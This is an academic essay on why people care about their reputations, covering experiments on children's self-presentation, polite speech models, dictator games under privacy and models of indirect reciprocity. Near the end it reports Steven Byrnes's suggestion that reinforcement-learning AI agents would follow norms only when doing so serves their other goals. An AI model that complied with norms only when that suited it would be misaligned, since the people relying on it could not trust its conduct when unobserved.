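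Everyone received a flat £4.50 and knew their choices would not affect it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much money people would give up for a good opinion. A happy face is also an imprecise sign of trust, as Btesh and colleagues acknowledge. A participant might have helped an unhappy sender just to cheer her up, or might have learned in practice which road went with which colour and face, without thinking about beliefs.

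### The toy that wouldn't work

Asaba and Gweon avoided some of these problems by giving preschool children real choices about what to show an adult. In their second experiment, each child tried two toys that the experimenters secretly controlled. An adult, Anne, watched the child fail twice with the first toy. The child succeeded on the third try, which Anne either watched or missed because she had just left the room. With the second toy, which Anne never saw, the child also failed twice and then succeeded. The experimenter then asked which toy the child wanted to show Anne.

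Showing Anne the second toy would have taught her something new about toys, but if she had missed the child's success with the first toy, showing her that one would have corrected her impression of the child. In the main sample of 100 three- and four-year-olds, 54 per cent chose the first toy when Anne had missed their success, compared with 29 per cent when she had seen it. An earlier sample of 70 children, including some five-year-olds, gave almost the same figures. Like the couriers, the children made less effort to impress someone who already had the right view of them.

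In another experiment, one adult saw a child only fail to work a toy and another saw the child only succeed. When asked which adult thought they could work the toy, 74 per cent of the children picked the one who had seen them succeed. When a second group was asked which adult the experimenter should tell, 69 per cent picked the one who had seen them fail. These children might only have wanted to avoid telling an adult what she already knew, but that can't explain the choice between Anne's two toys, since Anne already knew how the first one worked.

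The results were weaker when the children had to keep track of more. When Anne already knew how to work both toys, so the children had nothing to teach her, 69 per cent of one small group wanted her to hear about the toy she had seen them fail with. In a larger repeat, the figure was 62 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

The last experiment tested whether children would leave a flattering mistake alone. Anne looked at somebody else's drawing and mistook it for the child's. When it was worse than the child's own, 42 per cent of the children chose to draw again with her instead of playing with blocks, compared with 25 per cent when it was better. With only 64 children, this difference could also be chance. It became clearer after Asaba and Gweon left out children whose drawings hadn't suited their condition, but they had not planned to do this. So there is good evidence that young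 children will correct an outdated bad impression, but much less evidence that they will protect an undeserved good one.

Good and Shaw (2022) point out that a child may behave better in front of others just to get a reward or avoid punishment. That explanation is less likely here, because children could succeed in front of Anne, and perhaps earn some praise, by showing her either toy. *Children selectively demonstrate their competence to a puppet* (Asaba, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar preference in four-year-olds who had failed in front of a puppet. If the puppet had missed their later success, they preferred to show it the toy they could now work, provided that other people treated the puppet as an agent.

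### Giving up an apple in front of someone

People also have to recognise presentational goals in others. In *Action understanding with presentational goals* (2026), Btesh and colleagues had 100 American adults read 16 short picture stories. In one, Red and Green both prefer apples to oranges, and Red chooses first. Red takes the only apple when Purple is away, but takes the orange and leaves the apple for Green when Purple is watching.

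The other stories varied whether the two wanted the same fruit, how many apples there were, and what Red chose with and without Purple watching. After each story, participants used sliders to rate how Red felt about Green, how much he cared what Purple thought of him, and what he wanted Purple to think.

Most people concluded that Red wanted Purple to think he liked Green, but were unsure whether he actually liked Green. If Red left the apple when he was alone with Green but took it when Purple was there, they inferred that he liked Green and wanted to hide it. The model allows for this because the target $\rho$ can be any belief, including an unflattering one.

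Btesh and colleagues modelled these judgements as inverse planning, working out which goals would have made the observed choices sensible. Across the 16 stories, the model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.88 for how Red felt about Green and 0.96 for what he wanted Purple to think. The correlation was only 0.52 for how much he cared what Purple thought.

They made two changes after seeing this result, so neither was preregistered. The first assumed that people had read the question as "how much does Red want Purple to think he likes Green?", which raised the correlation to 0.63. The second assumed that about a third of people used a shortcut, judging that Red cares what Purple thinks if he chose differently in front of her and doesn't otherwise. This raised the correlation to 0.97.

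The shortcut is plausible, but it requires no reasoning about what Purple believes. A simpler statistical model that used only visible features of the stories, such as which fruit Red took each time, also predicted the average answers about as well as the repaired model. Btesh and colleagues' model predicted the spread of answers much better. For example, when Red was selfish only in front of Purple, some participants thought he cared a lot about looking tough and others thought he didn't care about her opinion at all. The simpler model could not match this split because it could produce only roughly bell-shaped spreads.

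The best evidence for the model is therefore the 0.96 figure for what Red wanted Purple to think, which required no adjustment. But the simpler model also did well on that question, so the result doesn't show that people must have reasoned about Red's view of Purple's beliefs.

### "It wasn't terrible"

A speaker may want to make an impression on a listener who is working out her motives. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020), Bob recites a poem and asks Ann what she thought of it. Her honest rating is from zero to three hearts, and she can say that the poem was, or wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing.

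The model gives Ann three goals. She wants Bob to learn her real opinion, she wants him to feel good, and she wants him to think she has a certain mixture of honesty and kindness. If $w$ is what she says, $s$ her real rating, $V(s)$ the value to Bob of deserving that rating and $\varphi$ the mixture she wants to project, her utility is

$$\omega_1 \ln P(s \mid w) + \omega_2\, E[V(s) \mid w] + \omega_3 \ln P(\varphi \mid w) - C(w)$$

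The probabilities and the expected value are based on Bob's beliefs after he hears her, the $\omega$s are the weights on her three goals, and $C(w)$ is a small penalty for using more words.

Suppose the poem deserved no hearts. If Ann says it was terrible, Bob learns the truth and concludes that she wasn't trying to be kind. If she says it was amazing, he may suspect that she was only trying to be kind. "It wasn't terrible" is vague and, strictly speaking, false, but it doesn't raise Bob's hopes very far, and it suggests that she cares about both honesty and his feelings.

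Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people what Ann would say if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. As the researchers had predicted, people chose more of these negative phrases for bad work when Ann wanted to be both. Only the model with all three goals reproduced this preference. It explained 97 per cent of the variation in answers, but the version without the kindness goal explained 96 per cent, so that figure alone is weak evidence for the full model. A comparison that penalises models for flexibility favoured the full model over the next best by a factor of at least 50,000.

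In the full model, Ann's image had more weight than either of her other goals in all three conditions, including the one where she only wanted to be informative. Yoon and colleagues never mentioned her image to participants, so this weight comes entirely from fitting the model. Participants were also choosing words for Ann rather than protecting their own reputations. And people may say "it wasn't bad" partly because others around them say it. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models polite speech as a mixture of strategy and community expectations.

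Wanting to look honest can also make a speaker less accurate. In Yoon and colleagues' model, a speaker who wants to seem informative talks more negatively than one who simply wants to inform, because listeners won't mistake a word like "terrible" for kindness. Yoon and colleagues speculate that a group whose members all wanted to look informative could become overly critical.

### Controlling what others see

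An action can be worth more or less to an agent with a presentational goal just because of who sees it, so the agent may be willing to pay to control what others see. In the earlier case, a bank either sends the lender a list of who has paid or destroys it. If the bank sends the list, Carol repays and is left with the lender's good opinion, which is worth 120 dollars to her. If the bank destroys it, she keeps her 100 dollars, and the lender's unchanged opinion of her is worth another 90. She would therefore pay up to 70 dollars to have the list destroyed, as long as the lender never found out. Alice and Bob, who are also leaving for good, would pay nothing.

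This gives observers a reason to be suspicious. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of how people react to good deeds, notes that we often infer motives that conflict with the visible act, and that anyone managing a reputation has to allow for this. Suppose that out of a hundred people in Red's place, 40 would leave Green the apple whether or not anyone was watching, 30 would do so only in front of an audience, and 30 never would. If Purple sees Red leave the apple and doesn't suspect a display, she will be certain that Red is kind. If she knows that only 40 of the 70 people who would leave it in front of her are kind, she will put the probability at about 57 per cent.

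A show-off who expects this has less reason to leave the apple. Suppose he would give it up only if doing so made Purple at least 80 per cent sure that he was kind. He leaves it if he thinks she will see this as proof of kindness, but not if he thinks she expects all thirty show-offs to do the same. If they all reason this way and take the apple, leaving it becomes proof of kindness again, and each of them would want to leave it. The show-offs' behaviour is stable only if ten of the thirty leave the apple. Forty of the fifty people who leave it are then kind, which is exactly 80 per cent, so a show-off is indifferent between leaving it and taking it. Psychological games deal with the problem by requiring beliefs and behaviour to be consistent in this way.

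The models in this section instead stop the reasoning at a fixed depth, much as interactive POMDPs do with their levels. The courier assumes that the sender isn't wondering whether she wants to look good. Red assumes that Purple's choice reflects only his taste in fruit and his feelings about Green, and never suspects that he chose it to be seen in a certain way. Bob may suspect that Ann is being nice, but not that she is trying to seem both nice and honest. Yoon and colleagues say that one could add a listener who suspects this too, but they think people reserve such reasoning for very special relationships.

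Stopping keeps the calculations manageable, but it means that in each model the person trying to make an impression never expects anyone to see through it. The participants who judged Red did see through him, and they doubted that he really liked Green slightly more than the model predicted. Unlike Purple, they had also seen him take the apple in her absence. Still, people who readily suspect a display might expect others to suspect them, and none of these experiments tested that. One test would be to repeat the courier experiment and tell half the participants that the sender has often met people who help only when she is watching. If those participants plan for her suspicion, they should put less effort than the other half into deliveries she can see.

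## Whether it is a mistake to care when nobody can respond

Bob keeps his 100 dollars when he moves abroad for good, because he will never need that lender again. In laboratory games, many people whose situation looks just like his give money away. Economists usually study this with the dictator game, in which a giver divides a sum of money between herself and a stranger, who has no say. In the standard version, they play once and don't learn each other's names. Yet 20 to 30 per cent of givers typically hand over half, according to *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009).

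The giver may simply want the stranger to have the money. But if her gift has anything to do with her reputation, she either wants to be thought well of for its own sake, is acting out of habit, or thinks somebody might find out.

### Envelopes full of blank paper

The experimenter is a possible audience as well as the stranger, since experimenters usually see who gave what. In double-blind experiments published in 1994 and 1996, Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe, Vernon Smith and a colleague hid this from the experimenter too. Each giver took an envelope containing ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips to a private spot, removed ten pieces of paper in any mixture, and sealed the rest for a stranger in another room. In one version, a few envelopes held only blank slips, so a recipient who got no money couldn't be sure that the giver had chosen to give nothing.

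About two-thirds of the givers left nothing, and fewer than one in ten left $4 or more. When the researchers weakened the privacy step by step, people gave more. This suggests that much of the generosity in ordinary dictator games is meant to look good to the experimenter. But Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Rami Zwick found no such effect with a different procedure in 1998. An elaborate routine for hiding what people take may also lead them to think the experimenter expects them to take it.

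The givers who still left some money don't fit Carol's motive well. If she trusted the envelopes, she would leave only blank paper, just as she keeps her money when the bank destroys its list.

Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes found in 2006 that some people will pay to leave a dictator game quietly. Givers first decided how to split $10 with a recipient. They then learned that the recipient didn't yet know about the game, and never would if they took $9 and left. About a third took the $9.

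Someone who cared only about money would have stayed and kept all $10. Someone who also cared about the recipient's welfare could have stayed, kept $9 and given him the other dollar. In another version, the recipient would not hear about the game whether or not the giver left, and he would receive any gift as part of his pay for a different task. Only one of 24 givers paid to leave in that version, so those who paid to leave in the first version apparently did so to control what the recipient knew.

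It is less clear why the givers wanted to control what the recipient thought. He wouldn't have known who the giver was, so he could have thought badly only of "whoever I was paired with". Perhaps some givers mind even that. They may instead have wanted to avoid disappointing him, like a taxi passenger who tips what the driver expects. They may also have worried that he would work out who they were.

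### Letting chance take the blame

Andreoni and Bernheim's theory starts from the puzzle of why so many people give *exactly* half. A taste for fairness doesn't explain it. Suppose a giver has $20 and her utility from giving $x$ is

$$(20 - x) - k(10 - x)^2$$

where $k$ measures how much she dislikes an unfair split. Very close to an equal split, the unfairness is tiny, but each cent she keeps is still worth a cent. She does best by keeping back $1/(2k)$ more than half. If $k$ is 0.5, she gives $9, and if $k$ is 5, she gives $9.90.

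Andreoni and Bernheim add that people like others to see them as fair. If the fairest people give half, or $10, someone who gives $9.90 looks a little less fair, so she has a reason to give the extra ten cents. People who care about fairness to quite different degrees therefore all give half.

To test this, the researchers let people act selfishly and blame chance. In each pair of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, one student, the giver, decided how to divide $20. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the giver was in each pair and how much each person got. Everyone knew the probability that chance would override the giver's decision, but nobody else could tell whether it had. In one version, with 29 pairs, an override gave the recipient either $1 or $19, with equal probability.

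| Amount given | No chance of an override | 75% chance of an override |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 69% | 34% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| Nothing | 17% | 10% |

Givers made each decision only after learning that it would count, so the probability of an override did not change what either person would earn from it. It affected only what others would infer. With no overrides, anyone who saw a recipient get $1 would know that the giver had chosen it. With a 75 per cent chance of an override, the recipient gets $1 by luck in 37.5 per cent of cases and by the giver's choice in another 12 per cent (48 per cent of the remaining 25). An onlooker who sees the $1 should then see only a 24 per cent chance that the giver chose it.

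A giver who gave nothing could not blame an override, because in this version an override never left the recipient with nothing. In two cases, a giver who had been keeping everything switched to giving $1 when an override became more likely, since she could blame an override for that amount.

These students met one condition of the test for intrinsic concern from the earlier section on belief-dependent utility, because their choices changed when only what others would learn changed. But the test also requires that nobody can respond, and these students could easily have met again on campus. Andreoni and Bernheim say they did not need to separate concern for the audience's reaction in itself from concern about later dealings. So Bob could have behaved the same way as Carol, to avoid a bad reputation among people he might work with.

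The same doubt applies to an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey that Andreoni and Bernheim mention. Nobody kept the whole sum when givers and recipients could identify each other, but all the participants were taking the same course.

### Pictures of eyes

Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported in 2005 that a drawing of eyes could make people more generous. Their participants played an anonymous $10 dictator game on computers, some of which showed a pair of stylised eyes in the background. In one comparison, 88 per cent of the people who saw the eyes gave something, against 55 per cent of those who didn't. A drawing can't see people or tell anyone what they did, so the result suggested that people protect their reputations without weighing the risk of exposure.

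It hasn't held up well. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses, one of how much people gave and the other of whether they gave anything at all. Neither found that artificial eyes made people more generous. (A 2019 meta-analysis by Keith Dear and colleagues did find that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft. But a sign with eyes above a bicycle rack may make a thief suspect that there is a camera, which is a perfectly good reason to leave.)

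This removes some of the evidence that concern for reputation is automatic. But it doesn't show that people always weigh who is watching, because a drawing may be too weak a cue to trigger a reflex that real observers would trigger.

### When a 2 per cent chance is enough

Promises of privacy sometimes fail. Suppose being generous costs 1 and getting a bad name costs 50. If the chance that a selfish act gets out is $q$, being selfish saves 1 for certain but has an expected cost of $50q$. Generosity is therefore worthwhile when

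$$q > \frac{1}{50} = 0.02$$

A person should be generous if they think there is a 5 per cent chance of exposure, but not if they think the chance is 1 per cent. This holds even if they don't care about other people's opinions for their own sake.

The same reasoning applies to Bob if there is some chance that lenders abroad will learn of his default. If a bad credit record there would cost him 5,000 dollars, he should repay his 100 dollars once that chance exceeds 2 per cent. In the introduction, Bob would never borrow from this lender again, and we also assumed that no other lender would find out, which people can rarely assume in practice.

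Larger gifts need a larger risk of exposure to justify them. If generosity costs 5 and a bad name still costs 50, the chance of exposure has to exceed 10 per cent. People who are hedging should therefore give less as their privacy improves. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) note in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* that people donate less when they have stronger signs that nobody is watching. But Carol would also give less in private, so this doesn't show that people are hedging.

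A bigger problem is that nobody knows how likely people are to be found out or how much a bad reputation would hurt them. If the loss would be 5,000 times what they give up by being generous, a one-in-5,000 chance of being found out is enough to justify generosity, and no laboratory can convince people that the risk is lower than that. A theorist who can assume any size of loss can explain any anonymous gift as a precaution. In a dictator game, a loss that large seems unlikely. An employer who heard that a student had kept $10 from an economics experiment probably wouldn't refuse to hire her.

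### Five hundred agents who might meet again

Delton and Krasnow (2014) illustrate the hedge with two people at an airport. You decline to share a cab with a stranger, whom you reasonably expect never to see again. He turns out to chair a department, and you miss out on a job because you declined. Sharing would have been little trouble even if he had been nobody in particular.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, used computer simulations to test whether natural selection would favour this kind of caution. In each simulation, 500 agents met in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. In the main examples, cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. Half the pairs played a single round, and the rest played several. Each agent saw only a noisy cue about which kind of pair it was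 in, and used Bayes' rule to work out which was more likely.

An agent that chose to cooperate played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. An agent that chose to defect did so in every round. Each agent inherited a probability of cooperating when it believed the interaction was one-shot. This probability was close to zero in the first generation, as it should be under the standard theory. Agents with higher payoffs tended to leave more offspring, and about one offspring in twenty had a slightly different probability from its parent.

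After 10,000 generations, the agents had become much more generous:

| Chance that a "one-shot" belief is wrong | Average length of repeated interactions | Cooperation despite that belief |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

We can see why by comparing the two possible mistakes. Let $b$ be the benefit of cooperation to the partner, $c$ its cost, and $n$ the number of rounds in a repeated interaction. Against a partner who plays tit for tat, cooperating earns $b - c$ in every round, while defecting earns $b$ in the first round and nothing afterwards. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the interaction is repeated, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

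$$\varepsilon > \frac{c}{(n-1)(b-c)}$$

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the limit is 12.5 per cent for five rounds and about 5.6 per cent for ten. All three cases in the table are above their limits, but the last is only just above, so selection there was weak. This probably explains why cooperation rose only to 47 per cent.

In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before concluding that an interaction was one-shot could evolve. They evolved to need a great deal, and with the same modest benefits they cooperated in about 60 per cent of interactions that really were one-shot and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

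Delton and colleagues ran thousands of simulations with different payoffs, lengths and proportions of one-shot pairs. One-shot cooperation usually evolved, except where cooperation brought little benefit even in repeated interactions. Agents in the model could not hear how another agent had treated others. Delton and colleagues expect that gossip would have made agents even more generous, and suggest that similar reasoning applies to the belief that nobody is watching.

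The result depends heavily on whether partners respond to defection with tit for tat or permanent defection. Suppose an agent could defect in the first round and then cooperate if it met the same partner again. Against tit for tat, it would get 3 and then −1 in the first two rounds, instead of 2 and 2, and the pair would cooperate from then on. The agent would lose only 2 by mistaking a repeated interaction for a one-shot one, so defecting first would be better unless the chance of a repeated interaction was above a third. In the simulated cases, that chance was only 16 or 7 per cent. A published reply to the paper made a related point, that generosity matters less in a more forgiving society. The original calculation still holds against a partner who never forgives. Delton and colleagues used such partners when they checked their results, because they also made agents occasionally defect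 by accident and wanted to make cooperation harder.

Other critics doubt that the model explains what people do in experiments. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, argues that it can instead explain why people have a psychology for following norms, though Delton and Krasnow read his work as an independent replication of their result. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, call the model "exceedingly flexible" in its most general form. This is much the same difficulty as with the calculation about a bad name, since one can nearly always find a relationship long enough to justify a given amount of caution.

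### Habits from places where reputation pays

In the first set of simulations, the hedging results from natural selection. An agent inherits a fixed probability of cooperating and applies it whether the chance of meeting again is 40 per cent or one in a thousand. This probability works well on average, but the agent would do better to defect when the chance is one in a thousand.

Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, compare caring when nobody can respond to sexual attraction. Attraction evolved to help men find partners who could bear children, but men are still attracted to women who are using contraception, because contraception didn't exist when attraction evolved. Their example of generosity is a traveller who tips a waiter in a country she will never visit again. On this account, she has inherited a psychology suited to small groups, where people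 who met once often met again.

People could also learn such a habit within their own lifetimes. Jillian Jordan and David Rand argued in 2020 that people use a rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake, and so protect it even when it isn't. They studied people who could pay to punish a stranger for refusing to share money with someone else. Punishing can show an audience that the punisher is trustworthy, but sharing shows it better, so people who could also share would gain less from punishing if others were watching.

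Nobody was watching in these experiments, so neither punishing nor sharing could show others anything about the participants. Yet across several studies with more than 6,000 people in total, participants punished more when they had no chance to share. The effect was larger among people who said they tended to rely on intuition rather than deliberation, but this difference did not appear when participants' reputations were actually at stake.

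This is better evidence for a habit than the drawings of eyes. Carol's kind of concern doesn't predict the result, because nobody was going to form an opinion of the participants. A hedger who suspected that the game wasn't really private might show the same pattern, but it is less clear why hedging should be more common among people who don't think much about their decisions. Participants may also have punished less when they could share because those who had just kept their own money felt hypocritical about punishing selfishness, though Jordan and Rand report some evidence against this.

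Being generous out of habit can be a sensible policy. Suppose a shopkeeper has a hundred dealings a year and benefits from being generous in 95 of them. Being generous in the other five loses her 1 each time, or 5 in all. If identifying those five took effort equivalent to losing 0.1 in every dealing, the effort would total 10, so she does better to be generous to everyone. But if an experimenter has convincingly told a participant that nobody will ever know what she did, she has nothing to check, so the effort of checking can't justify her generosity.

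### Approval as an innate reward

In 2025 the researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a brain mechanism that would make people care about approval even in private. He thinks the brain has a built-in reward function that makes pain feel bad and food feel good when we are hungry. Part of this function, which he calls approval reward, makes us feel good when friends or people we admire seem pleased with us, and bad when they seem displeased.

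According to Byrnes, merely imagining their reaction produces a weaker form of this reward, which is how he explains pride. He suggests that people imagine such reactions perhaps thousands of times a day, often without noticing. Someone who wears what her friends like, or keeps a promise that nobody will check, gets a little pleasure from imagining how her friends would react if they could see her.

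The proposal would explain why being sure of privacy doesn't remove the concern. Byrnes compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the anxiety. Similarly, a private act can feel bad because it resembles earlier occasions when others found out. He thinks this effect may be very small, and that people will often break norms anyway when they are confident of getting away with it.

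Approval reward resembles Carol's motive because the agent wants approval for its own sake, and it resembles a habit because the feeling spreads to situations where nobody will approve or disapprove. It differs from hedging in whose opinions should matter most. Byrnes expects people to care most about the opinions of those they like or admire, whereas a hedger should care most about the opinion of whoever could do her the most harm, including an enemy.

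One reader of Byrnes's proposal objected that if approval reward can explain saving up for a car, as Byrnes suggests, it can explain almost anything, and that it was unclear what the theory predicts that a rival wouldn't. Another suggested that concern for approval might be learned rather than innate. When a situation is too complicated to work out, asking what one's community would approve of is a good shortcut, and a person who has learned it might tip in a restaurant she will never revisit. On that view, approval reward is a habit of the kind Jordan and Rand describe.

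A third reader doubted that approval reward could explain how people first came to enforce norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so some other motive must have come first. Byrnes replied that enforcement might have started with ordinary anger at people who make one's life worse. Once others had learned to read anger as a sign of what someone values, people could win approval by showing it.

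Byrnes says the neuron groups he proposes are hypothetical, so the evidence for the mechanism is mostly that it would explain many things people do. He expects AI agents built around reinforcement learning to lack the mechanism unless their designers add it, and so to follow norms only when that serves their other goals. But he thinks today's language models do show some of the behaviour it produces, because they learned by imitating people.

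### An experiment with insurance

Existing experiments do not separate these explanations because they rarely control both what others learn and how they can respond. How much people will pay to keep a selfish choice secret would be a better measure than generosity, since concern for the recipient's welfare gives them no reason to buy secrecy.

Suppose the giver and an observer live in different countries and communicate only through the experimenter. In one condition, the observer learns what the giver chose but can never identify or contact her. In another, he can also pay her a bonus. In a third, a computer deletes her choice before anyone sees it. In every condition, she can pay to replace a selfish choice with a message that says only that chance decided the split.

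She can also buy insurance that pays $20 if anyone in the experiment ever learns who she is. If she refuses it at 10 cents, she presumably thinks the chance of being identified is below half a per cent. The offer separates her doubts about privacy from her interest in other people's opinions.

| | Observer learns but can't respond | Observer learns and can pay a bonus | Nobody learns |
|---|---|---|---|
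| Intrinsic concern | pays for secrecy | pays for secrecy | doesn't pay |
| Hedge | pays only if she also wants insurance | pays to protect the bonus | pays only if she also wants insurance |
| Habit | pays at first | pays | pays at first |

Participants should play many rounds and see evidence that the privacy is real. A habit should then weaken, especially after the experimenter asks them to think about who could find out, while intrinsic concern should stay as strong as before in the first condition. If approval reward explains the payments, people should pay something in all three conditions and more when the observer is someone the giver admires, and their payments may decline more slowly than they would with an ordinary habit. People who refuse the insurance but keep paying for secrecy from an observer who can't respond are unlikely to be hedging.

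### What would count as a bias

Someone with an intrinsic concern for others' opinions may give up money for the good opinion of a stranger she will never meet. Judged by her own aims, this isn't a mistake if the opinion is worth that much to her. A hedger isn't making a mistake either if her estimates are reasonable. If she overestimates the chance that people will notice or care, as people did in the earlier studies of blunders and T-shirts, she is biased even though her reasoning is sound.

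Following a habit is a mistake in a particular case if the agent has good reason to think the case is private and would rather have the money, though the policy behind the habit may still be good. This is like Parfit's distinction between a rational disposition and an irrational act, except that the shopkeeper could easily make an exception once somebody told her which dealings were private.

An evolutionary explanation doesn't settle whether the behaviour is rational for the person who inherited it. Delton and colleagues show how one-shot generosity could have helped agents reproduce, but a giver in a laboratory may not care how many descendants she has. A taste for sugar presumably helped our ancestors too, but it can still lead someone to eat more than is good for her by her own standards.

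Approval reward is the hardest to classify. Suppose a giver is certain that nobody will ever know what she does, but she would still feel ashamed if she kept all the money. If the shame is as bad for her as losing $2, and she could avoid it by giving away $1, then giving is the better choice, even if she thinks the feeling is silly. The feeling may be out of proportion to any danger, and she might be glad to be rid of it, but as long as she is prone to it, it is as real a burden as the lost dollar. Similarly, someone who is afraid of spiders may be sensible to sit away from one, even if they know it can't get out of its box.

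## Whether agents do better together when they track reputations

What is rational for an agent can be bad for its group. Even when everyone reasons well, tracking reputations can make a group much better off, or leave its members worse off than if nobody had tracked them.

### Helping people who can't return the favour

Suppose people in a town ask one another for help with moving house. The helper loses 1 unit of utility and the person moving gains 5. The town is large, so anyone Ruth helps will probably never be in a position to help her. But if people prefer to help those who have helped others, somebody else may help her in return. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

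Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated indirect reciprocity by giving every player an image score, which rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player inherits a threshold and helps anyone whose score is at least that high. In one run with 100 players, each had only two or three interactions in a lifetime, and players with higher payoffs left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone with a score of zero or more and refused everyone else.

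This works only if people know enough about one another. Let $c$ be the cost of helping, $b$ the benefit, and $q$ the chance that someone knows the record of the person asking. Suppose everyone helps unless they know that the person asking refuses to help others. Over one turn at being asked and one at asking, a helper gets $b - c$. A refuser pays nothing, but gets help only from people who don't know his record, so he expects $(1-q)b$. Helping is better when

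$$b - c > (1-q)\,b, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{b}$$

In the town, people must therefore know one another's records more than one time in five.

This assumes that the refuser already has a bad record. He starts without one, so there must also be enough rounds for him to get one and lose help because of it. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds has to exceed $(bq+c)/(bq-c)$. In the town, this threshold is 1.5 if everybody knows every record, but 9 if people know them only a quarter of the time. If all records are public and people play ten rounds on average, people who check records do better than refusers only when they make up more than about 24 per cent of the population. Gauthier's constrained maximisers had a similar problem when there were few of them.

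Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups because each person sees a smaller share of what goes on. When about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population over time in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Cooperation also isn't permanent. Once refusers have died out, people who help everyone do as well as people who check records, and can become common by chance. When too few people check records, refusers come back.

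People seem to use records of others' past behavior when deciding whom to help. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski put Swiss students into eight groups of ten. A student could give up 2 francs so that another got 4, after seeing how often the other had given. The students knew that the recipient could not pay them back, but they gave more often to those who had been generous.

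### Why refuse a refuser?

In 2001 Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected that image scoring gives people no good reason to refuse help to those who refuse others. Suppose Tom, who never helps anyone, asks Ruth for help. Helping him would lower her payoff by 1. Refusing would avoid that loss, but it would lower her score just as much as refusing a generous neighbour, and a lower score could lose her a favour worth 5. If she cares only about her own payoff, she should help him. But if everyone reasons like this, Tom gets as much help as anyone else, and nobody gains from a good reputation. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who considered only their own scores, fewer than one interaction in a thousand was cooperative.

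One solution is to let people choose whom to help. Ruth can then keep up her record by helping somebody more deserving than Tom. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) models this kind of choice and reports almost maximal cooperation, whereas random pairing produced cycles of cooperation and defection.

Another is to judge refusals by who was asking. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched through all the simple ways of doing this. Suppose the town sees everyone as either good or bad. Its verdict on Ruth can depend on whether she was good before, whether the person asking was good, and whether she helped. That makes eight situations, so there are 256 possible sets of verdicts. Combined with 16 possible rules for when to help, they make 4,096 combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight that keep cooperation high and stable, now known as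 the leading eight.

Under all eight norms, refusing to help a good person earns a bad reputation, and helping one earns a good reputation, even for someone known to have refused before. A good person can also refuse to help a bad one without harming her reputation. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) note in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* that people mostly seem to judge in line with these principles, though the evidence is mixed on whether they excuse good people who refuse to help bad ones.

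Glynatsi and colleagues also work out exactly when such rules are stable. Let $R$ be the probability of having a good name after an act, and $\Delta v$ the long-run value of having a good name instead of a bad one. Helping is the better choice when

$$\left[R(\text{help}) - R(\text{refuse})\right]\Delta v > c$$

If verdicts don't depend on the helper's own past, and people help only those with a good name, $\Delta v$ equals $b$. This is because a person's good name lasts until someone next asks them for help, and on average they get to ask for help once before then.

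Image scoring fails this test when Tom asks for help. Helping him gives Ruth a good reputation for certain and refusing gives her a bad one, so the left side is 5 and she should help. If the town excuses her refusal, she has a good reputation either way, so the left side is zero and she should refuse.

The formula also shows how often the official verdict can be wrong before the rule stops working. If it is wrong with probability $\mu$, helping a good neighbour is worthwhile when $(1-2\mu)b > c$. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, that holds as long as fewer than 40 per cent of verdicts are wrong. Nobody could then gain by abandoning the rule, even if people refused many good neighbours by mistake.

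It needn't matter much either if observers miss some of what people do. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, consider observers who see only some acts. Suppose the town sees half of them and everyone shares the resulting record. Refusing a good neighbour is then half as likely to give Ruth a bad reputation, but a bad reputation lasts twice as long on average, because her next good deed may also go unseen. In Glynatsi and colleagues' formula, the two effects cancel. This doesn't contradict Nowak and Sigmund's condition, because their $q$ is the chance that the person deciding whether to help can find out the other person's record, not the chance that an act is seen and recorded.

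### When people keep their own lists

These results assume that all players share the same opinion of each player, even if that opinion is wrong. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models players who each keep a private list of who is good and who is bad. They see 90 per cent of the acts they aren't involved in, and mistake help for refusal, or the reverse, 5 per cent of the time.

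The trouble is easiest to see with stern judging, one of the leading eight. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that natural selection favoured this rule in their model. Under stern judging, a person is judged good if she helps someone good or refuses to help someone bad, and bad otherwise. Suppose Ruth misreads something Sam did and is the only person who thinks he is bad. When she refuses to help him, everyone else thinks worse of her. When Ben helps him, she thinks worse of Ben, so she and the others now disagree about Ruth and Ben as well as Sam.

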